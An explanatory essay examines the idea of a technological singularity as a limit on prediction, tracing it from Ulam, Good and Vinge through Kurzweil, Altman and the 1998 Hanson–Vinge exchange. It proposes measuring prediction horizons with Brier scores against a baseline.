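# The singularity as a limit on prediction: what the claim means, why it is tied to exponential growth, and whether it can be tested

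## The claim and where it came from

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which technological change makes the earlier rules of human affairs useless as a guide. Most writers say the cause would be the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. Many add that people living before that point cannot judge what would happen after it. They usually connect this limit to exponential growth in technology, especially in computing. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

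In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, with Altman's, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed for the article, denied that a singularity had begun, because the AI systems in the news were not setting their own goals, a test that does not involve prediction.

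### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam wrote the memoir, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

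This is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. It is one undated sentence at the end of a paragraph about the value of abstract science, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Ulam also reported only that human affairs could not continue as before, which leaves open whether someone could foresee what would replace them.

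"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page Ulam used another term from the same field, writing that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but they fit together, since a singularity is a point that such an extension cannot pass through. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had taken too rational a view of history.

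The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In this passage, Good does not give a growth rate or claim that the outcome is unforeseeable.

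Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of intelligences greater than our own. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983; the key lines are in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Once people create such intelligences, he wrote, history will pass through a change that nobody can see into, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for science fiction writers. He argued that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

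Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge gave the reasoning in full. Computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, now four years away. Such intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". He used an analogy with evolution to show how large the change would be. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from animals.

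Vinge wrote that the singularity would be, from the human point of view, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and called it a point at which "our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers were the first to notice the problem, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now reached it in the near future.

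Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said this was where he differed from von Neumann. He argued that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". Other writers did not include this condition. In the magazine *Analog* in 1989, M. Stiegler described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us.

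Vinge's later remarks differ on how much people can foresee. In comments from 2003, printed in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that takes decades or more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff much more amenable to planning, which is hard to reconcile with an opaque wall, since planning needs some foresight. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called events after the singularity as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and added that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". If unforeseeability is part of the definition, nobody can discover it by studying technology, though it remains open whether any event will ever fit the definition.

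### Two images from physics

Vinge took his comparison from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Von Neumann was almost certainly not thinking of black holes, since the physicist John Wheeler did not introduce that name until 1967.

Hawking explained in *Roger Penrose Public Lecture* that when a large enough star runs out of fuel, its own gravity makes it collapse into a black hole. In the simplest calculation, the star shrinks to a single point of infinite density at the centre, called a singularity. Physicists build their theories on the assumption that space-time is smooth and nearly flat, but at the singularity its curvature is infinite. Einstein's theory fails there because its equations have no meaning, so nobody can use them to predict the future.

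The event horizon lies further out, at the boundary where gravity is just strong enough to drag light back, so no signal from inside ever reaches an observer outside. The equations still work there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a person who falls through notices nothing unusual and could not locate the horizon by any local measurement. The horizon also keeps the rest of the universe predictable, because the breakdown at a singularity cannot affect anyone outside the horizon that surrounds it. Roger Penrose conjectured that every collapsing star produces such a horizon. Hawking thought this almost certainly true, although theorists have found counterexamples to several ways of stating it.

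The two images imply different things about history. If something like a singularity lies ahead, our models will fail at that point, and we would need a better theory to fix them, however close we get to the date. The world beyond something like an event horizon may follow intelligible rules, even though we cannot see it from here. People who cross the horizon will find out what is there, perhaps without noticing that they have crossed.

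Writers often use the singularity and the event horizon interchangeably. Vinge's 1993 essay describes models that people must discard, which fits the singularity, and a wall that nobody can see through, which is closer to the horizon. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) applied to technology Hawking's remark that "our ability to predict the future" would break down at a singularity, and a few paragraphs later placed the unknowable "beyond the imagined event horizon". In a press extract in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, Vinge compares his turning point to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", though it is the horizon that lies at the edge. Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) with "We are past the event horizon" and later wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He also forecast what AI systems would do in 2026 and robots in 2027, so he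 did not think that passing the horizon had made forecasting impossible.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut objects to the borrowing altogether. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017) describes an early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. The model predicted that the electrons would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms are singularities, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut wants people to treat predictions of a technological singularity the same way, as a sign that the model is wrong. He adds that nobody can extrapolate an exponential beyond the range in which it holds.

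This is a strong objection to anyone who reads an infinite value off a chart and expects it to occur in the world. It is weaker against Vinge, whose claim required only that our models fail, and Hut agrees that a singularity signals such a failure. Hut also moves from infinities to exponentials as if one led to the other, which is a common mistake.

### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. At 7.2 percent a year, a quantity doubles about every ten years, whatever its size. Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the simplest case half as long.

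The three invented quantities below all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles after 10 years, then after 5 more, then after 2.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 20 years, so the quantity grows without limit as year 20 approaches. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every 10 years, and its value is large in year 100 but finite, as it is at every other date. All three quantities have the same values in years 0 and 10, so measurements from those two years alone could not tell them apart.

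Singularity writers often say "exponential" when their description fits hyperbolic growth better. In Vinge's runaway, for example, more intelligent minds arrive at ever shorter intervals. Altman's account is closer to a true exponential. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". That is a fair description of an exponential, on which no year stands out as the singularity.

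### The argument in numbered steps

Without the physics, the argument that connects growth to the limit on prediction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some quantity that matters to human affairs, such as computing power or machine intelligence, grows exponentially or faster.
2. Growth of that kind eventually defeats human judgement about what comes next.
3. So there is a point beyond which we cannot judge what would happen.

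Writers usually offer evidence for the first premise, such as a chart of computer hardware, and then go straight to the conclusion. They mostly leave the second premise unstated, though it is not obvious. Vinge's own forecast counts against the simplest reading of it, because he used the steady curve that hardware had followed for decades to predict a range of dates for superhuman intelligence. A defender can answer that the curve lets us predict the quantity but not its consequences. For example, we may know how fast computers will be in twenty years and have no idea what people will do with them. This may well be right, but supporting it requires an account of how consequences depend on the quantity, which the curve alone does not provide.

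Vinge reached the conclusion by a different argument, that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. This argument does not depend on growth. His essay uses the growth curve mainly to estimate when such minds will arrive, and they would be just as hard to predict if they arrived after a century of slow progress.

The premises also don't justify the word "point" in the conclusion. Our judgement might get steadily worse the further ahead we look, as it does in weather forecasting, without failing at any particular date. The following sections first establish which kind of breakdown the conclusion describes, then examine each premise in turn.

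## Which breakdown is meant and how to measure it

The claim that judgement breaks down at the singularity could mean any of four things: a mathematical model gives meaningless values, nobody can forecast events, people cannot understand the later world even when they live in it, or change comes faster than people can react. Each can happen without the others, and each takes different evidence to refute.

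### Four kinds of failure

A model gives nonsense values when its equation has no finite answer at some date, like the hyperbolic quantity in the earlier table at year 20. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses this as the strong definition of a singularity. The weak definition requires only that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. The paper favours the strong definition because a quantity that grows to infinity passes every possible threshold, so nobody has to agree on which threshold counts. This argument applies to levels of machine intelligence but not to prediction, because being unable to forecast events is not a level of machine intelligence. The exact date when a hyperbolic equation breaks down can also be calculated in advance from the equation itself.

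Showing that the equation stays finite at every date is enough to refute a claim of this kind. Exponential equations do, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many proponents argue only for exponential growth.

A looser version of the claim is much harder to refute. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, quoted in Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), wrote that such singularities do not occur in reality but foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, as in a phase transition. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any quantity following such a curve must leave it before the critical date. Unless proponents describe the new regime in advance, any departure from the curve will seem to confirm the claim.

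A failure of forecasting means that people living before some date cannot predict what happens after it. The claim is false if forecasters do better than an uninformed guess on many questions about what happens after that date. One group with a solid record would be enough to refute it, but no number of poor records would prove it, because someone else might do better.

The claim that people could not understand the world after the singularity has to be tested once that world exists. The claim would be false if people with ordinary minds could learn how that world works well enough to answer new questions about it. Successful forecasts would not settle the matter, because prediction and understanding do not always occur together. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from patterns in their records without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them, while a casino owner understands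 how a roulette wheel works but cannot predict the next number.

Stiegler's 1989 description of people overwhelmed by the effort to keep up is about reaction, which can be tested by comparing how much warning people get with how long they need to respond. Suppose a regulator takes eighteen months to write a rule for products that change every six months. It will always be late if it waits to see each product, but it can be on time if it can forecast the products two years ahead. So the claim that people cannot keep up is false for any institution that gets more warning than it needs to respond. People can also foresee an event and still fail to react. Vinge's hard takeoff takes a few hundred hours, so people who had expected one for decades could still respond too slowly if they had not prepared beforehand.

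### Where prediction sits among the definitions

Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The table lists them with some of the proponents he names. The last column, added here, gives the failure each meaning implies without further assumptions.

| Meaning | Proponents | Failure implied |
|---|---|---|
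| A. Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth in technology | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | None |
| B. Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Flake | None |
| C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | None |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | None |
| E. Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge | Forecasting |
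| F. Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin | None |
| G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette | The old model stops applying |
| H. Inflexion point: growth stops accelerating and starts to slow | Theodore Modis | None |
| I. Infinite progress in finite time | Few, if any | The model gives nonsense values |

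Only the prediction horizon is a claim about forecasting. In Sandberg's wording, either rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". The two causes give separate arguments, so refuting one does not refute the other. The definition also refers only to current knowledge, and people may know more by the time the date is close.

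Sandberg thought that most uses of "singularity" fall into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He spent the rest of his paper reviewing equations for the growth of economies, populations and knowledge, and did not model the prediction horizon separately.

Other definitions combine the groups. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Amnon Eden defines the singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. He compares the discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole and says that we can neither understand nor foresee what may follow. His term therefore covers both a failure of understanding and a failure of prediction, and showing that people could understand the later world would not show that they could have predicted it.

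Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted the field in much the same way as Sandberg. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) he separated a modest core claim from a strong claim for each school:

- The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, which let us predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive.
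- The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that minds able to improve minds create a positive feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly.

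Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim because it predicts what happens after that arrival, and with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim because it assumes that the old pace continues.

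The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that the future is predictable, which is a problem for anyone who derives the limit on prediction from exponential growth. The core claims are compatible, but they imply only that a strange future will arrive quickly, and somebody may still have foreseen that future. A defender can still distinguish between the quantity, which the curve predicts, and its consequences, but must then specify which questions the limit on prediction covers.

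Yudkowsky also called the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity". This is true of Vinge's use of the word, but the sentence Ulam published in 1958 does not mention prediction.

### The 1998 exchange with Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson tried to define the concept more precisely with Vinge. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that conversations about the singularity had covered too many topics to examine any of them properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to improve human beings through technology.

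The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word "singularity" covered at least three separate ideas. He called them Verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and Unpredictability, a date after which nothing can be forecast except perhaps what physics alone implies. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and people could still predict the future, the definition would determine whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

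Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because it tended "to create a mental block". He also noted that it is a strong claim, since the claim is that knowledge of the later world is impossible to obtain, not just that we have little of it now. Anyone who accepted this would have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability would hold, and he listed several things he expected to be able to predict.

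Another commentator, Damien Broderick, passed on an early classification by Sandberg that included a "Wall, or Prediction Horizon", a date after which everything gets too weird for us to predict or understand much. Sandberg was more worried about a different version, in which humans become something unknowable. He complained that many discussions of it stop at the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity.

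In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He agreed that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He denied that anything would become infinite, and said that suggesting this was the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He had liked the mathematical term for its idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

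This was a large but incomplete retreat from the image of a wall that nobody can see through. Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but that a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. The new wording was also about understanding rather than forecasting. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, and Vinge did not say how much less, or to whom.

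Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about AI and the future of technology, thought that the answer depended on the observer. For most people, he wrote, the point had already arrived, because they had never had a useful model of how modern civilisation develops. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer, can be crossed at many different places, and keeps moving. On the email list, Michael Lorrey similarly argued that people whose intelligence grows as they advance will see further ahead, so the singularity will always lie in the future.

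In his reply of 19 September, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the change as a horizon, and he liked that the word implies ongoing change. But he kept "singularity" for two reasons. First, "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes that people had been flexible enough to absorb, and he expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the traveller remains the same person. He wrote that one could describe a human child as merely an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that the image of crossing a horizon no longer seems to fit.

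His reasons concern the size of the change and the identity of the person who goes through it. Neither affects whether an outside observer could have forecast the change, and he had largely accepted Chislenko's point that the limit on prediction depends on the observer. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) later made the same distinction between viewpoints, with separate sections on the singularity from the outside and from the inside.

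Hanson was at first fairly satisfied. On 7 September he wrote that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real dispute was over timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants may become very hard to imagine in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

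The discussion kept drifting to other people's singularities. When Hanson complained that it was breaking up into a list of possibilities, Yudkowsky answered that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract, and that a debate required "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". On 16 September Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on those opinions or defend them.

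Hanson's complaint is a little harsh, since Vinge had offered some signs that superhuman intelligence was on its way. These included persistent technological unemployment and a shift among software engineers from deterministic methods to ones that resemble biology. But the complaint is fair on the question of whether people could forecast what that intelligence would do, because these signs wouldn't help us judge that.

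### A measure of how far ahead people can forecast

The most useful starting point in the exchange came from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked what it means to call an event predictable. Few events are certain, but the information available before the 1996 US presidential election justified a very high probability that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen considered a future predictable to the extent that we do not have to assign equal probabilities to all the possibilities. He therefore found it ridiculous to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, because we can at least exclude some futures, such as those that the laws of physics forbid. He also wrote that understanding does not necessarily imply prediction.

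The criterion needs two additions. We have to check the probabilities against what happens, because anyone can assign unequal ones. We also have to specify how the possibilities are divided, because "equal" depends on the division. If each possibility is equally likely, war has a probability of one half when the possibilities are war and peace, but two thirds when they are nuclear war, conventional war and peace.

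Roman Yampolskiy's definition, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), is much stricter than Nielsen's. He calls a system unpredictable if we cannot precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even when we know its goals. He adds that this does not rule out forecasts that do better than chance, so a system could be unpredictable in his sense and predictable in Nielsen's. For example, you can be certain that a chess program will beat you but unable to guess its moves.

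Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. This works for comparing how surprising two events were, but it is a poor test of forecasting skill, because someone who never changed their beliefs would register no surprise however wrong they were.

A score against a baseline avoids that problem. Chislenko had remarked that every prediction has an observer who estimates selected quantities for a certain time ahead, and this already gives three of the five things that a measure has to specify:

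- The forecaster may be one person, a panel, a statistical model, or people working with AI. A limit for one of these need not be a limit for the others.
- The question set fixes what people try to predict. Questions that physics alone can answer should stay out of it, since even Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability allows for those.
- The lead time is the interval between the forecast and the date on which the answer is known. The same questions should be used at every lead time, or a change in score may only mean that some questions were harder.
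- The scoring rule turns forecasts and outcomes into a number. It should reward people for stating what they really believe.
- The baseline is the uninformed forecast that the forecaster has to beat.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", subtract 1 if the answer was yes or 0 if it was no, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

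Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance gets the best expected score by saying 70 percent, so exaggerating doesn't help.

The prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which the forecaster still beats the baseline. In the invented example below, one forecaster answers the same 200 questions about technology at four lead times. The answer to 60 of them, or 30 percent, is yes. Suppose 30 percent is also the historical frequency for questions of this type. A baseline that always predicts 30 percent scores 0.21. Skill is the percentage by which the forecaster improves on that score.

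| Lead time | Probability given to the 60 likeliest questions, and how many came true | Probability given to the other 140, and how many came true | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80%, 48 | 10%, 12 | 0.103 | 51% |
| 3 years | 60%, 33 | 20%, 27 | 0.184 | 12% |
| 5 years | 50%, 24 | 20%, 36 | 0.211 | about 0 |
| 10 years | 50%, 18 | 20%, 42 | 0.229 | −9% |

At one year, the forecaster gave 80 percent to 60 events. The squared error is 0.04 for each of the 48 that happened and 0.64 for each of the 12 that did not. She gave 10 percent to the other 140 events. The squared error is 0.81 for each of the 12 that happened and 0.01 for each of the 128 that did not. The total is 20.6, and dividing by 200 gives an average of 0.103.

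Her horizon lies somewhere between three and five years. Even the three-year result is not very secure, because her gain over the baseline is 0.026, about twice its standard error, and that standard error was calculated as if the questions were independent. Questions about technology are rarely independent, because a single breakthrough can decide dozens of them at once.

The length of the prediction horizon depends heavily on the baseline. At ten years the forecaster cannot tell which events will happen, since 30 percent of her favourites came true and so did 30 percent of the rest. Her score of 0.229 still beats the 0.25 of someone who says 50 percent to everything, but only because she leans towards "no" and most of the answers are no. Her horizon is therefore longer than ten years by Nielsen's criterion of unequal probabilities, but less than five when she is measured against the historical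 frequency. People who disagree about whether the future is predictable may simply be using different baselines.

At five years, she could still tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, since 40 percent of the events she favoured happened, compared with 26 percent of the others. Her score did not reflect this because her probabilities were too far apart. If she had said 40 and 26 percent, her skill would have been about 2 percent, which is too small to detect with 200 questions. Part of what looks like a limit on prediction may therefore be overconfidence, which people can correct.

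### Fixed limits and moving horizons

Measuring a horizon once gives a distance, but the claim about the singularity is about how that distance changes over time. Suppose that in 2030 a panel can forecast at most 20 years ahead, to 2050. Three things could happen next.

| Date of forecast | Moving horizon | Shrinking horizon | Fixed limit at 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 years, to 2050 | 20 years, to 2050 | 20 years, to 2050 |
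| 2040 | 20 years, to 2060 | 10 years, to 2050 | 10 years, to 2050 |
| 2045 | 20 years, to 2065 | 7 years, to 2052 | 5 years, to 2050 |
| 2050 | 20 years, to 2070 | 5 years, to 2055 | none |

With a moving horizon, the panel can always forecast 20 years ahead. It could not forecast 2050 in 2030, but it can by 2040, and it never reaches the limit. With a fixed limit at 2050, no forecast extends past that year, even one made just before it. The shrinking horizon in the table halves every ten years, which makes planning harder, but it never reaches zero, and after 2040 the panel can forecast past 2050.

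If *H* is the horizon at date *t*, the last date the panel can see is *t* + *H*. A fixed limit at date *T* means that *t* + *H* never gets past *T*, so *H* has to fall to zero by then. If the horizon shrinks by less than a year per year, the panel can see later dates as time passes, but the horizon can still end at a fixed limit. For example, if the panel could see 20 years ahead in 2030, to 2050, and the horizon shrank by six months every year, it would reach zero in 2070.

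All three columns have the same value in the first row, so a person in 2030 who cannot predict past 2050 has no evidence, from that alone, that anything special will happen in 2050. The shrinking horizon and the fixed limit also match in 2040, so measuring in both 2030 and 2040 would not distinguish them.

Vinge remarked that the unknowable had moved much closer for science-fiction writers. This describes a shrinking prediction horizon, and it implies a fixed limit only if the horizon keeps shrinking to zero. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the singularity posted online for feedback, asked for the arguments for and against this assumption, that the timescale of predictability only ever decreases.

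Hanson saw no wall. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". The measure can distinguish a fog from a wall, because skill in a fog declines gradually as lead time increases, as in the Brier example, while a wall makes skill depend on the calendar date as well. To look for a wall at 2050, one would compare forecasts with the same lead time for dates before and after it, such as five-year forecasts for 2049 and 2051. If the 2049 forecasts did well and the 2051 forecasts had no skill, the difference would be due to the date rather than the lead time.

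The result also depends on whether the forecaster changes. People who adopt better tools every decade might keep seeing as far ahead as before (a moving horizon), while a person in the same world who refuses the tools sees less and less far (a shrinking horizon). Vinge makes much the same point when he concedes that an enhanced person would speak of a horizon. Anyone who claims that "we" will lose the ability to predict has to specify whether "we" includes people with whatever help they have by then.

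### Two objections to the measure

One objection is that nobody can yet ask the questions that matter most. In 1985 no forecaster could have asked how much companies would spend on search-engine advertising in 2015, because the web didn't exist. A panel might do very well on the questions it thought of and miss everything important. The horizon we measure would then be too long, perhaps by a lot.

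The objection is partly right, and wording questions carefully only reduces the problem. Forecasters in 1985 could have asked what share of advertising newspapers would carry in 2015, and a good answer would have captured much of the effect of search engines on newspapers, even if nobody had imagined search engines. Questions about life expectancy, energy use or the number of people in paid work keep their meaning through most technological changes. But someone still has to choose the questions, and Chislenko observed that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He listed population, energy consumption, expansion into space, and computer memory and speed as successive examples. Vinge agreed, but thought computing deserved special attention more than the others because of its plausible link with superhuman intelligence.

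Researchers can measure how much a question set leaves out. In 2040, for example, a panel that has not seen the old forecasts could list the 40 most important developments since 2030, and judges could count how many of them the 2030 questions touched on. If the count is ten, the questions covered a quarter of the important developments, and good scores on them should impress us less. If that share fell from one decade to the next, the decline would be evidence for the objection. Forecasters can also give a probability that the most important development of the next decade will be something not on their list. If those probabilities prove accurate, forecasters know roughly how much they are missing, even if they cannot say what it is.

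The other objection is that a wide forecast can be honest. A person who does not know what will happen and says so has judged the situation correctly, and it seems wrong to call this a breakdown of judgement. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* keeps "inherent unpredictability" in its definition, but makes the related argument that we can expect profound changes without being able to say what they will be. That expectation is itself a forecast and could be wrong, so the unpredictability in the definition cannot cover everything.

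The scores distinguish a forecaster who admits ignorance from one who is overconfident. If the forecaster in the example had answered 30 percent to every question at ten years, she would have matched the baseline exactly and had a skill of zero. Instead she claimed knowledge she did not have, and her skill was −9 percent. She is past her horizon in both cases, but her judgement failed only in the second. People can also make useful decisions with zero skill. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down this year, but it makes a profit because it knows roughly how many will.

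The insurer's method works only if past frequencies continue to hold, and the breakdown is more serious if they don't. Suppose the answer to 30 percent of the questions has historically been yes, but after some date this rises to 70 percent while cautious forecasters go on saying 30 percent. Their Brier score would be 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 percent to everything. They would have lost their sense of how uncertain to be, along with their ability to predict particular events. This comes closest to the definition of a singularity as the point where the earlier rules of human affairs become useless as a guide. It could be detected by checking whether forecasts based on historical frequencies score worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent.

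## What exponential growth does and does not do to prediction

A fixed limit on prediction needs a date, and an exponential curve does not supply one. If a quantity doubles every ten years, it doubles between 2000 and 2010 and again between 2090 and 2100. Change the labels on the vertical axis, and the second stretch of curve fits exactly over the first. In symbols, a quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every d years follows

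x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

An exponential curve that doubles every d years has a finite value at every date. Moving s years along it multiplies every value by the same number, 2^(s/d), and leaves the shape unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line.

### The knee that moves

The same curve seems to have a bend when plotted on ordinary axes. Kurzweil calls this bend the "knee of the curve" in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and he thought technology was just reaching it.

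The axes produce this bend. The last value on the chart sets the height of the page, so everything more than a few doublings earlier lies almost flat along the bottom. Suppose readers see the knee where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height. That is always 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. For a quantity that doubles every ten years:

| Last year on the chart | Year of the apparent knee |
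|---|---|
| 2000 | 1967 |
| 2050 | 2017 |
| 2100 | 2067 |

On the chart that ends in 2100, the value for 2017 is 0.3 percent of the chart's height, and nobody would notice anything there.

The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) raised this objection when its author had reached only page 10 of Kurzweil's book. It quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who remarked that if you wait five years and plot the curve again, the knee will have moved forward five years. A commenter, Keith Duggar, corrected the post's claim that exponentials are "scale-free". A scale-free curve keeps its shape when you stretch the time axis, but an exponential has its own timescale, the doubling time. The doubling time determines how fast the curve grows but doesn't single out any date.

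Kevin Kelly (2006), in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, argued that the near-vertical part of the curve also appears at the end of any chart one draws. One of his examples was Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the gap between major events in history against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the present day, which placed the singularity in the present. Kelly added a note that the singularity "never comes" when he reposted the essay twenty years later.

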